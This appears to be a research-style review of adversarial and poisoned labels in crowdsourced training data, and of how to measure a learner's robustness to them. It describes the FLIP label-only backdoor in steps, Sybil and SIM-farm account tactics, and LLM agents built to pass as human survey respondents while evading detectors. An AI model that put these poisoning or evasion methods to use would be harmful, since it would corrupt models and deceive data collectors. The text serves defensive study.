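A limit on volume thus means that an attacker needs extra identities, which may cost money even though false labels are almost free. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account of fighting spam and fraud at Google, reports that attackers respond to companies' limits on each account or internet address by acquiring more of them, and that this demand is a major reason for the busy black markets in both.

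Many platforms try to limit how many accounts a person can open by sending a one-time code to the user's phone. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) uses an index from the University of Cambridge to track the daily price of getting around this check on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Sellers mass-produce fake accounts in what the university calls SIM farms. Min (2025) reported in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds* that a verification can cost as little as 8 cents. At that price, the phone checks would cost about $4 for 49 accounts and about $80 for enough accounts to outnumber 1,000 honest labelers. Stricter rules do raise the price. In Japan and Australia, where SIM cards are expensive or require photo ID, a verification costs several dollars.

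Even a perfect check at sign-up can't stop an attacker who takes over existing accounts. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) describe spammers whose bots controlled large collections of hijacked webmail accounts. The owners were real people with real histories, so the accounts looked legitimate.

Attackers can also hire people. *Man vs. Machine* (2014) studied websites that connect paying customers with workers willing to run malicious campaigns, and collected data on such workers on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Human workers can solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep out bots. Machine-learning detectors recognized the workers with 95–99% accuracy, but were much less reliable when workers changed their behavior or when administrators of the hiring sites tampered with the detectors' training data. Verifying that each labeler is a distinct person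 doesn't establish that they are acting in good faith.

### Labelers run by language models

Until recently, running many accounts meant either employing many people or using bots that gave poor answers. With language models, an attacker can run many accounts without doing either. The best evidence for this comes from online surveys, which recruit from many of the same platforms as labeling projects.

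Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that fills in surveys using OpenAI's o4-mini model. It gives each fake respondent an age, education and income, remembers earlier answers, and types with plausible typos. It made ten mistakes in 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It usually declined to try questions that were suspiciously hard for a human, such as a request to write FORTRAN code. Adding a single instruction never to answer negatively about China reduced the share of answers that named China as America's main military rival from 86% to 12%.

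Westwood also calculated how many such respondents it would have taken to change the apparent leader in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. It would have taken between 10 and 52, in polls that averaged 1,599 people. This is at most about 3% of the sample, far below the 44% needed to ruin the vote in the table above. The polls were vulnerable because the race was close. If one candidate leads by 16 people, 17 extra answers for the other are enough. Similarly, a small share of adversarial labelers can reverse the result on an item that divides honest labelers, even though it would make no difference on an easy one.

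The program still needs accounts, and Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would have to create them and get the survey company to select them. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, mainly object that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining a fake identity on a platform that checks devices, records behavior over time and looks for groups of similar accounts. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the question. But the point is sound, and Westwood's experiments didn't test it.

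In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) estimated how many survey respondents are AI agents. They first gave twelve detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, then kept the five that nearly all the humans passed and many of the agents failed. One test measured typing rhythm, and another hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Of the verified humans, 2.4% failed at least one of these five tests. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Amazon permanently closed on September 30, 2026. These are rates of suspicious behavior, which can include a person pasting in an answer from elsewhere.

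*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint funded by Prolific, found much lower rates. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the preprint flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies and around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor and resembled the work of scripted bots more than that of a modern language model. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and hadn't let outsiders examine its detector. The preprint also used only participants with high approval ratings, which may explain some of the gap. Both studies found that Mechanical Turk was far worse than the other platforms.

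Zhang and colleagues also asked outside experts to build agents that could pass undetected. Six experts who hadn't seen the survey all failed. A seventh, who knew the tests and could practice on them, built an agent that was never caught by the tests it tried to evade. The agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues consider this too expensive to be a realistic threat, and add that the enrollment checks on the cleaner platforms seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once.

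The cost only deters people who take surveys for money, though. Someone who wants to change a result would pay about $324 for 52 answers at $6.23 each, plus the cost of the accounts. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, write that AI agents have been getting cheaper quickly. They expect platforms to turn to video, eye tracking and other biometric checks. These would make each identity more expensive to fake, but would also drive away people with good reasons to avoid a registry, such as undocumented workers and political minorities.

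Most people who hand their work to an AI agent probably just want the payment, but they can still weaken a majority vote because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 40% of labelers use the same model and all get the same answer from it, and that the model and the remaining humans are each right 90% of the time. A majority vote of five labelers is then right 95.6% of the time, compared with 99.1% if everyone's errors were independent. The vote's error rate is about five times as high, although each labeler is still right 90% of the time and none gives wrong answers on purpose.

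Identity checks don't prevent this, because a verified person can still consult a model. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, puts reported use of language models at close to one third in text-heavy crowd work. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* found that 45% of Prolific participants in a pilot tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. The pilot result is weaker evidence than the review's figure, because copying and pasting only hints at AI use.

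### Tay and the Gmail reports

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and within hours it was posting offensive messages. Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" in a post quoted by PCWorld. That fits a multiple-adversaries attack, but Lee did not say how many people took part or how much each wrote, so Dawson and Polikar have no basis for calling it flooding.

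It isn't clear that Tay learned from false labels. Lee didn't explain how the attack worked. A Microsoft spokesperson told eWEEK that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", and many observers suspected a function that made the bot repeat whatever a user typed after "repeat after me". If Tay only echoed its users, the attack misused a feature and involved no training data. PCWorld reported a common belief that Tay also absorbed the phrases into its vocabulary, which would be closer to data poisoning, but Lee's statement doesn't confirm this.

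The attacks on Gmail's spam filter fit the definitions better, because the attackers aimed deliberately false labels at a training set and chose which messages to label. Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of their own spam as "not spam" to shift the filter in their favor. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

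Bursztein doesn't give the number of accounts behind each attempt, so the labeler share is unknown. Earlier cases suggest that a few people can make up a large share by using many accounts. In 2010, Virus Bulletin reported that Microsoft had sued a spammer and several of his companies for gaming its filters, after phony webmail accounts marked their messages as "not spam". The hijacked accounts in *Spam or ham?* also voted "not spam", which kept the spammers' addresses in use for longer. If the Gmail attackers worked this way, each attempt was a flood if we count people as labelers, but a multiple-adversary attack if we count accounts.

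Bursztein also describes a campaign by real people. In 2017, a group of 4chan users tried to lower the CNN app's ranking in the Apple and Google app stores with thousands of one-star ratings. A limit of one rating per person would do little against such a campaign.

Besides a quota or declining weights for each user's spam reports, Bursztein recommends two precautions that don't depend on counting users. Developers can run the new filter alongside the old one on the same traffic and look for unexpected changes, and they can refuse to release a filter that makes mistakes on a curated set of known attacks and normal messages. Both can catch an attack spread over thousands of accounts if the attack changes the filter's decisions on messages the developers test.

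## What the false labels say, and why it changes the damage

The same number of false labels can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose half the labels in a collection of handwritten digits are correct and the other half come from adversaries who pick digits at random. Pictures of 4s then get the correct label 55% of the time and each wrong label 5% of the time. If the adversaries always answer 9 instead, pictures of 4s are labeled 4 half the time and 9 half the time. Across the whole collection, 90% of the adversaries' labels are false in both cases.

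A model trained on everyone's pooled labels tends to learn the most common label for pictures that look alike. A rough measure of a false-labeling rule's strength is therefore the share of labels that must come from adversaries before some wrong answer becomes as common as the right one. The table gives this share for ten equally common digits, assuming honest labelers never make mistakes and everybody labels random pictures.

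| Adversary's rule | Share of the adversary's labels that are false | Label share at which a wrong digit ties |
|---|---|---|
| Any digit at random | 90% | Only at 100% |
| A random wrong digit | 100% | 90% |
| Always 9 | 90% | 50%, for every digit but 9 |
| Full flip, each digit to one fixed wrong digit | 100% | 50% |
| The same flip, but only 80% of the time | 80% | 62.5% |

With two classes, an adversary has only one wrong label to choose, as when a labeler flips a preference between two chatbot replies. Adversaries who flip only some of their labels do less damage per label, but they are harder to tell from careless honest labelers. Some adversaries give only correct labels until the collector trusts them.

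*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) derives the 90% and 50% limits for an ideal classifier. It also reports tests of real networks on CIFAR-10 using CleanLab, which tries to remove mislabeled examples. With 60% of the labels wrong, accuracy was 82% when each class's errors were spread over five wrong classes, 73% with two, and 22% with one. With 20% wrong, the number of wrong classes made almost no difference.

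Random labels can do little harm. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labeled examples to MNIST for every correct one, and a network still classified over 90% of test digits correctly. In that mixture, the right digit gets about 11 of every 101 labels, and each wrong digit gets about 10. In another experiment, they used 20 noisy labels per correct one and made some wrong labels more common than others. Accuracy barely changed until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one.

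Rolnick and colleagues kept all the correct labels and tuned the learning rate for each noise level, which probably helped. In *Co-teaching* (2018), ordinary training on MNIST reached only 66% accuracy when half the labels were replaced with errors spread evenly across the digits. Accuracy was even lower, 57%, when only 45% of the labels were wrong, because each digit's errors all went to the same other digit.

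The flood of 49,000 adversarial labels against 9,000 honest ones is a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Even with ten random labels per correct one, Rolnick and colleagues needed only about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST. A flood of random labels would therefore probably do little damage, so a flooder has good reason to choose the false answers more carefully.

### The second-best guess

Dawson and Polikar assume that an intelligent adversary gives the false answer most easily confused with the right one. Each of their adversaries is a neural network that assigns a probability to every digit and then reports the digit with the second-highest probability. They call this rule arg2max, by analogy with argmax, which picks the highest. Suppose two adversaries look at the same picture of a 4 and assign these (made-up) probabilities:

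| | 4 | 9 | 7 | Other digits combined | Label given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 9 |
| Adversary B | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4 |

Suppose two adversaries label the same image of a 4. Adversary A recognizes the 4 and labels it a 9. Adversary B mistakes it for a 9, tries to lie, and accidentally gives the correct label, 4.

Such accidents can't be very common on MNIST. If adversaries misread 7.6% of digits, as the good-faith networks did, at most about 3,700 of the 49,000 labels in the flood are accidentally correct. The number is probably lower, because the adversary's second guess also has to be the right digit. The noise rate in that flood is therefore between 79% and 86%, compared with the adversaries' label share of 84%. In a two-class task, the adversary gives the correct label every time it misjudges an item, so an incompetent adversary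 does less harm.

Using the second-best guess as the false label changes the learner's answer with the fewest lies. Suppose adversary A's probabilities are accurate, so that 70% of pictures like this one are 4s and 20% are 9s. If adversaries relabel a fraction p of the 4s as 9s, the label 9 has a share of 0.20 + 0.70p and the label 4 has 0.70(1 − p). The label 9 becomes more common than 4 once p exceeds about 36%. Relabeling the 4s as 7s instead would require more than 46%. Oyen and colleagues show that for any item, the likeliest wrong class is always the most harmful choice.

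The rule may also make adversaries agree without communicating. If each of three adversaries has a 60% chance of picking 9 as its second guess, all three answer 9 about 22% of the time. Three who chose wrong digits at random would agree only about 1% of the time. But second guesses can differ, as they did on Dawson and Polikar's 4.

Experiments give the rule less support than the theory does. Rolnick and colleagues found that errors directed toward the digits a network most often confused with the true one did slightly less harm than errors directed toward digits in a random order. These errors depended only on the true digit and not on the individual picture, so the experiment doesn't test arg2max directly. Still, it would be rash to assume that the second-best guess is the most harmful false label an adversary can choose.

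### Control of labels and control of items

Dawson and Polikar's adversaries mislabel every picture they receive. A labeler who can't choose the pictures can still choose which ones to mislabel. According to Oyen and colleagues, false labels do the most damage on the clearest items, those whose true class is much more likely than any other. Enough false labels on these items can create a false boundary in the middle of a class, whereas those on ambiguous items affect answers that were already uncertain. In Oyen and colleagues' simulated data, mislabeling clear items significantly lowered a network's accuracy with only 10–20% of labels wrong.

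An adversary who controls only labels can even plant a backdoor triggered by a mark that appears in none of the training pictures. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) describes an attack called FLIP that does this in three steps. The attacker first trains models on a private copy of the data that includes marked pictures with false labels, and saves the models at many points during training. Next, the attacker searches for labels on the original, unmarked pictures that would change a model's parameters in nearly the same way at each training step. These labels are mixtures of several classes, so the attacker then picks the pictures whose mixtures most strongly favor a wrong class and changes their labels to that class.

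Changing 2% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels made the backdoor work 99.4% of the time and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 1.8 points. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced the attack with 3% of labels changed. Their network classified 99.7% of trucks as deer when a faint wave pattern covered the picture. With a small patch instead of the wave pattern, the attack worked only 32% of the time in their setup, compared with 99.9% in the original.

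FLIP depends heavily on which labels the attacker changes. If a collector assigns pictures at random and the attacker receives 2% of them, only about 20 of the 1,000 best pictures to mislabel will be included. Random assignment should weaken the attack but may not stop it, since Jha and colleagues found that FLIP still works when the attacker doesn't know all of the training data.

Adversaries who write or alter the items themselves have more options. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make a spam filter useless. The attacker doesn't need false labels. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), every altered picture labeled "bird" does show a bird, yet the alterations plant a backdoor. The noise rate is zero, so checking the labels against the pictures would find nothing wrong. In Bursztein's account, the Gmail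 spammers controlled both the messages and the labels.

### Helpers and trolls in SafetyMix

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds of adversary on one task. The researchers worked at Meta, which wanted its chatbots to learn from the public's feedback. The paper's benchmark, SafetyMix, tests how well a classifier learns to separate safe from unsafe text when some of its labels come from trolls. The users are simulated, and their text is drawn from a pool of 30,000 real utterances, 10% of them unsafe. Half the pool is ordinary text, and crowdworkers wrote the other half to be difficult for a classifier.

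| User | Text supplied | Labels given |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | Correct |
| Troll | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | 80% flipped |
| Master troll | Difficult, safe and unsafe | 80% flipped |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | Partly random |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and difficult, safe and unsafe | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and difficult, safe and unsafe | Always "unsafe" |
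| Gaslight troll | Difficult, unsafe only | Always "safe" |

The safe troll labels everything safe and the unsafe troll labels everything unsafe, so their error rates depend on the mix of utterances they supply. If that mix matched the pool, the safe troll would mislabel about one utterance in ten and the unsafe troll about nine in ten. The gaslight troll also labels everything safe, but it is wrong every time because it supplies only unsafe text.

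In the main experiments, half the users were helpers and half were trolls of one type. The training set had 200 utterances, about ten per user. Ju and colleagues measured balanced error on correctly labeled test data. Balanced error averages the error rates on safe and unsafe text, so the rarer unsafe text counts as much as the safe text.

With helpers only, standard training gave an error of 4%. Flipping trolls raised it to 31% and lazy trolls to 16%. Flipping trolls did more damage partly because they made 40% of all labels wrong, while lazy trolls made at most 25% wrong, since a random choice between two answers is right half the time.

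Gaslight trolls made half of all labels wrong, more than the flippers did, but the classifier's balanced error was only 21%, probably because these trolls never mislabeled safe text. A classifier with that error could still be poor at blocking abuse. If all its mistakes were on unsafe text, a balanced error of 21% would mean that it let 42% of unsafe text through.

### Filtering examples and filtering users

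Ju and colleagues tested defenses based on cross-validation. They split the training data into three parts, trained a model on two of them, and used it to predict the labels in the third. They repeated this for each part, so every example got a prediction from a model that hadn't trained on it. An example-level filter removes or flips labels that disagree too strongly with the prediction. A user-level filter adds up the disagreements for each user and removes all the examples from the users with the highest totals. They also tested Soft Bootstrap, which keeps all the examples but shifts each label toward the model's prediction.

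A hypothetical example shows why it helps to judge users by all their labels instead of judging each label separately. Suppose the cross-validation model is right 80% of the time. If the collector removes every label that disagrees with the model, it loses 20% of the correct labels and keeps 20% of the false ones. A helper will disagree with the model on about two labels in ten, while a troll who flips 80% of labels will disagree on about seven. Removing every user with at least five disagreements in ten labels would remove 94% of the trolls and only 3% of the helpers. But if the trolls' labels reduce the model's accuracy to 50%, both groups will disagree with it equally often and the filter will be useless.

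Removing both suspect users and suspect examples cut the error from 31% to 12% when trolls flipped labels. The remaining error was still three times the error with helpers only.

Against gaslight trolls, standard training had an error of 21%, and every method that removed data did worse. Soft Bootstrap, which removes nothing, only matched standard training. Removing whole users raised the error to 38%, even though the filter removed 63% of the trolls' data and nothing from other users.

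The filter missed the rest because the model used to check the trolls had been trained on labels from other trolls who marked the same kind of text as safe, so its predictions often matched theirs. Dey and Islam measured a similar weakness in images, with 3% of labels changed to plant a backdoor. They compared each picture's label with the labels of the pictures most like it and scored how often this check ranked a false label as more suspicious than a correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The check scored 0.546 when they measured similarity with a network trained on the false labels, and 0.967 when they used a public image model that had not been trained on them.

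Removing 63% of the trolls' data made the classifier worse. The 37% that was missed doesn't explain this, and Ju and colleagues didn't establish the cause. Their published procedure suggests one possibility. After filtering the training set, they train a model on what remains and use it to clean the validation set, a separate group of examples that helps decide when to stop training. If that model has learned from the remaining gaslight trolls, it may keep the trolls' validation labels and discard honest labels on unsafe text. Training would then favor a classifier that lets unsafe text through.

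A filter's success at finding false labels is a poor predictor of how a model trained on the remaining data will behave. Dey and Islam also concluded this after retraining a network on each filter's output. On two of four pairs of image classes, a rival method ranked false labels better than theirs, but the backdoor was more than twice as effective in the network trained on the rival's output as in the one trained on theirs.

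### From simulated trolls to real users

Ju and colleagues also tried their methods on 527 utterances from 81 real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta put online in August 2022. User-level filtering again worked well. The test was small, but Meta had already stated in *BlenderBot 3* (2022) that it planned to use such filters on the data the chatbot would keep learning from.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test a year later in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. They trained a model on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from BlenderBot 3's users to predict whether people would judge a reply good or bad. The user-level filter raised the model's accuracy only from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 labels from paid crowdworkers instead gave 88.8%, so better labels helped far more than filtering did.

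The filter may have had few false labels to remove. By a rough automatic measure, about a quarter of the conversations were hostile or toxic, but much of the feedback in them seemed genuine. Crowdworkers approved of 81% of the replies that users in these conversations had liked, but only 36% of those the users had marked off topic. Many people who insulted the chatbot apparently still rated its replies honestly, so a collector who treats every abusive user as an adversarial labeler will lose useful labels.

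*Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) used the text behind SafetyMix to test whether trolls' labels could be corrected instead of removed. In the simulations, five of 50 users labeled each of 200 utterances. A statistical model grouped the utterances by the pattern of answers they received and estimated how each user answered in each group. When 90% of users were trolls who flipped 95% of their labels, the method recovered the true labels with high accuracy. It did badly when the same number of trolls answered at random. The method can reverse labels that are flipped consistently, but random labels, which do less damage in pooled training, contain no information about the true ones.

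The method needs one outside fact, because the labels alone can't show which group of utterances is safe. Ilagan assumed that the larger group was safe. This was true of this dataset, but an adversary who also supplies the text could make the assumption false by sending mostly unsafe utterances.

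## Measuring robustness as loss of performance under rising attack

Most of the SafetyMix results are for a single attack strength, with trolls making up half the users. A developer can't learn from them what happens when trolls make up 10% of users, or 60%. To find out, an experimenter can corrupt the training data to several degrees, train a new model on each version, and test every model on the same correctly labeled data. Plotting test performance against the strength of the attack gives the learner's *degradation curve*.

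Dawson and Polikar propose measuring robustness with curves that plot accuracy against the level of attack. A robust learner loses little or no accuracy as adversarial labels increase, while a weak one loses a lot. They don't reduce the curves to a score, and they warn against treating their accuracies as benchmark results because they are interested in each algorithm's overall trend. Comparing trends works well when one curve stays flat and another falls sharply, but it is harder when two curves cross. The shape of any curve also depends on what the experimenter puts on the horizontal axis.

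### Four ways to measure the strength of an attack

The strength of an attack can mean the number of adversarial labels, the adversaries' share of the labels or of the labelers, or the noise rate. The same results can look very different when plotted against each of these measures. For example, a hypothetical learner might face a data flood in which nine honest labelers supply 1,000 labels each and get 7.6% of them wrong, while one adversary supplies only false labels.

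| Adversarial labels | Label share | Labeler share | Noise rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 17% | 95% |
| 7,000 | 44% | 10% | 48% | 91% |
| 12,000 | 57% | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| 49,000 | 84% | 10% | 86% | 5% |

This learner looks fragile when accuracy is plotted against the number of adversarial labels, from 0 to 49,000, because it fails within the first quarter of the plot, but it looks fairly robust when accuracy is plotted against label share, because accuracy is still above 90% when the adversary supplies 44% of the data. Labeler share is useless here, since it is 10% in every row after the first while accuracy in those rows ranges from 95% to 5%. In a multiple-adversaries attack where everyone gives the same number of labels, label share and labeler share are equal, so the choice between them doesn't matter.

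The noise rate includes both honest mistakes and deliberate ones, so this learner's curve would start at about 8% instead of zero. The noise rate also depends on how often the adversaries lie. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* plots error against noise up to a rate of 50%, where every user is a troll who flips half of their labels and the classifier does no better than chance. A reader could easily mistake that point for a population that is half trolls. In the main SafetyMix experiments, half the users were trolls, but the noise rate was only 40% when the trolls flipped labels.

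Experimenters can't always choose the noise rate. Dawson and Polikar used labels from neural networks, whose error rates nobody can set exactly in advance, so they fixed the amount of adversarial data, measured the noise rate afterwards, and plotted every result against both.

For a developer, the most useful axis is probably the quantity that limits the attacker, which is the number of labels if labeling takes effort and the number of accounts if accounts are hard to get. The share of labels that are false doesn't show how many the attacker must submit. Reaching 50% takes 9,000 false labels if there are 9,000 honest ones, but a million if there are a million honest ones.

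### Reducing a curve to one number

Suppose learner P is 98% accurate without an attack, 96% accurate at a label share of 20%, and 60% accurate at 40%. Learner Q starts at 92% but falls only to 90% at a label share of 20% and 85% at 40%. P is the better choice at 20%, but Q is ahead by 25 points at 40%. If accuracy falls in a straight line between the measured points, the curves cross at a label share of about 24%. Without more measurements, we can't tell where between 20% and 40% they actually cross.

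Learner R gives the same answer for every picture in a ten-digit task, so it is right 10% of the time with or without an attack. The table lists scores for all three learners. A₀ is accuracy without an attack, and Aₓ is accuracy at attack strength x. Cells with two numbers give results for label shares of 20% and 40%.

| Measure | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop, A₀ − Aₓ | 2, 38 | 2, 7 | 0, 0 |
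| Relative loss, (A₀ − Aₓ)/A₀ | 0.020, 0.388 | 0.022, 0.076 | 0, 0 |
| Equalized loss, (100 − Aₓ)/A₀ | 0.041, 0.408 | 0.109, 0.163 | 9, 9 |
| Average accuracy from 0 to 40% | 87.5% | 89.25% | 10% |
| Breakdown point, if "useless" means under 70% accuracy | about 34% | above 40% | 0% |

R gets a perfect score on relative loss even though it has learned nothing. Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2015) make this objection in *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness*, using a classifier that guesses between two equally common classes and stays at 50% accuracy whatever the noise. Poor classifiers tend to have small relative losses because they have little accuracy to lose. A poor classifier that happens to improve under noise has a negative loss.

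Sáez and colleagues propose equalized loss instead. It equals the relative loss plus (100 − A₀)/A₀, which penalizes the mistakes a learner makes without any attack. An older measure compared each learner with the best possible classifier for the data, but that classifier's accuracy is usually unknown, so equalized loss uses 100%. R's score of 9 is by far the worst of the three.

To compare the measures, Sáez and colleagues changed 10% of the training labels at random in 32 datasets and trained a decision tree and an SVM on each. On the "vowel" dataset, the SVM's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 87.1% and the tree's from 78.6% to 74.9%. The SVM had the lower equalized loss, but the tree had the lower relative loss even though it was less accurate than the SVM both with and without the noise.

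Equalized loss adds little to a plain comparison of accuracies. On all 32 datasets, the classifier with the lower equalized loss also had the higher accuracy under noise. When the two measures disagree, plain accuracy seems the better guide. A learner that falls from 100% to 80% has an equalized loss of 0.20, while one that falls from 84% to 82% has 0.21. The second learner gets the worse score even though it lost only two points and is more accurate under attack.

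The area under the curve, divided by the width of the range, gives the average accuracy over that range. Q's average is slightly higher from 0 to 40%, but if the experiment had stopped at 20%, P would have won by 97% to 91%. The average also treats every attack strength as equally likely. A developer who expects either no attack or an attack with a label share of 40% could compare expected accuracies instead. If the attack has probability p, these are 98 − 38p for P and 92 − 7p for Q, so Q is the better choice once p exceeds about 19%.

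The breakdown point is the smallest adversarial share at which a learner's output becomes useless, so measuring it requires choosing an accuracy below which the output counts as useless. With a limit of 70%, P breaks down at about 34% (again assuming straight lines) and Q somewhere beyond 40%. With a limit of 50%, neither breaks down in the range tested.

P's small loss at 20% did not predict its collapse. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) explains why a curve may start almost flat. Suppose that training on honest data alone would minimize the test error. Replacing a small fraction ε of the data with poison moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε. But near a minimum, error grows with the square of the distance from it, so the damage is proportional to ε². Doubling a small attack should then quadruple the damage. Q roughly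 follows this rule, as its loss rises from 2 points to 7, but P's rises from 2 to 38.

The rule requires the training objective to change smoothly with ε, and the language models that Halder and colleagues trained didn't follow the rule. The researchers corrupted a fraction of the training text and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts new text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly Cεᵃ, where a was not a whole number and both C and a varied with model size and training length. A curve fitted to one model therefore may not reliably predict the results for a larger one, even if the training method is the same.

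### The worst labeling rule

A learner's degradation curve also depends on how attackers choose the false labels, so each labeling rule produces a different curve. The table gives the average and largest balanced error that Ju and colleagues found for each method across the six kinds of troll in SafetyMix.

| Method | Average error | Worst error | Most harmful troll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 23% | 31% | Flips labels on ordinary text |
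| Soft Bootstrap | 21% | 28% | Flips labels on difficult text |
| Removing suspect users | 23% | 38% | Gaslight |
| Removing suspect users and suspect examples | 13% | 28% | Gaslight |

Removing both suspect users and suspect examples is clearly the best of these methods on average, but in the worst case it only ties with Soft Bootstrap and is barely better than standard training. The average is a reasonable guide if all six kinds of troll are equally common, but an attacker who knows which method the developer uses will pick the rule that does the most damage. The true worst-case error may be higher than any in the table, since an untried rule could do more harm. To draw a worst-case curve, an experimenter would test every rule at every attack strength and keep the lowest accuracy at each strength.

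### What to compare the attacked learner with

In Dawson and Polikar's multiple-adversaries experiment on MNIST, the honest labels fall from 58,000 to 5,800 as adversaries replace nine of the ten labelers. Part of the drop in accuracy would have occurred even if those nine had submitted no labels.

To measure that part of the loss, the experimenter needs a control run on the same honest labels with no adversary. Suppose a learner reaches 99% accuracy with ten honest labelers, 97% with only four of them, and 60% with those four plus six adversaries. Losing the six honest labelers lowers accuracy by 2 points, and adding the false labels lowers it by another 37. Without the control, the experimenter would attribute all 39 points to the false labels.

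A flood removes no honest labels, but it adds genuine pictures along with the false labels. A semi-supervised learner, which learns from unlabeled pictures as well as labeled ones, can benefit from those pictures. Dawson and Polikar's method includes such a learner, so its accuracy could in principle rise as the flood grows. As a control, an experimenter can add the same pictures without labels.

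SafetyMix also includes an *oracle* that removes every troll example, to show how well a perfect filter would do. Against trolls who flip labels, the oracle's error was 8%. The best filter cut the error from 31% to 12%, which is 19 of the 23 points that perfect filtering would have removed. With helpers only, the error was 4%. The oracle probably did worse than that because it had fewer examples to learn from. A method that corrects flipped labels instead of removing the examples, like Ilagan's, keeps more data and might do better than the oracle.

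Experimenters can also give a learner too much help when they tune it. For example, if they set SafetyMix's user-level filter to whatever threshold works best on correctly labeled data, the learner gets information that a developer with only crowdsourced labels wouldn't have. Dawson and Polikar call this "unfair data leakage". They used the settings each algorithm's developers recommended, with minor adjustments that they tested without adversaries. Ju and colleagues chose settings using 24 validation utterances, which could also carry trolls' labels.

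A learner run with its recommended settings may do badly only because those settings don't suit the new data. Dawson and Polikar expect that tuning would bring only minor improvements and wouldn't change the overall findings, but they didn't test this. Some developers have a small set of trusted labels. An experiment meant for them can reasonably use trusted labels for tuning, provided that every learner gets the same ones and the comparison includes a model trained on the trusted labels alone.

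### Repeated runs

Results vary between runs with the network's random starting point, the assignment of items and the labelers' mistakes. Dawson and Polikar repeated each MNIST experiment ten times and each experiment on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, five times. They reported the mean accuracy with a 95% confidence interval based on Student's t-distribution. If s is the standard deviation between runs, this interval extends 0.72s on either side of the mean for ten runs and 1.24s for five.

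Confidence intervals for mean accuracy can mislead near a learner's breaking point, where only some runs collapse. Suppose three of five runs reach 95% accuracy and two fall to 20%. The mean is 65%, which is far from every run, and the confidence interval goes from 14% to an impossible 116%. Plotting each run separately would show the two groups.

Averaging doesn't remove all the variation either. The SafetyMix oracle's error, averaged over ten runs, was 8% for one kind of troll and 5% or 6% for the others. Once the trolls' examples are gone, the remaining data should be much the same in every case, so this gap may be mostly chance. If so, a difference of two or three points between methods on that benchmark means little.

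### Attacks that adapt to the defense

Testing a defense against a fixed attack can make the defense look much better than it is. With a quota on each account, the performance curve stays flat as a single account submits up to 49,000 labels, but an attacker who learns about the quota can get around it with Sybil accounts. A fair test lets the attacker choose the attack after learning how the defense works.

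Halder and colleagues include an attack of this sort in their theory. Their learner limits the influence of extreme examples by cutting off values above a threshold τ, and the size of the poisoned values grows with τ, as if the attacker knew the threshold. Raising τ lets in more poison, while lowering it discards more of the rare honest examples that carry useful information. In the general version of the theory, the error from cutting off honest data is proportional to τ^(−β) and the effect of the poison to ετ^γ, where β and γ are positive constants. When the learner picks τ to balance the two, the damage is proportional to

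ε^(2β/(β+γ)).

The exponent is always below 2, so a sufficiently small attack does more damage than the square rule predicts. If β and γ are equal, for example, the damage is proportional to ε, so cutting the attack to a tenth of its size cuts the damage to a tenth instead of a hundredth.

The AI company Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favors the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. That advantage is smaller for a system that keeps collecting labels, such as a spam filter, because an attacker can see what worked and try again.

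### Whether a fraction is the right unit

Diochnos distinguishes noise, which has a rate and so corrupts more examples as the dataset grows, from poisoning, where the attacker has a fixed budget. If the collector gathers ten times as much honest data, a poisoner who had a small share of the data is left with roughly a tenth of that share, so one might expect the attack to weaken.

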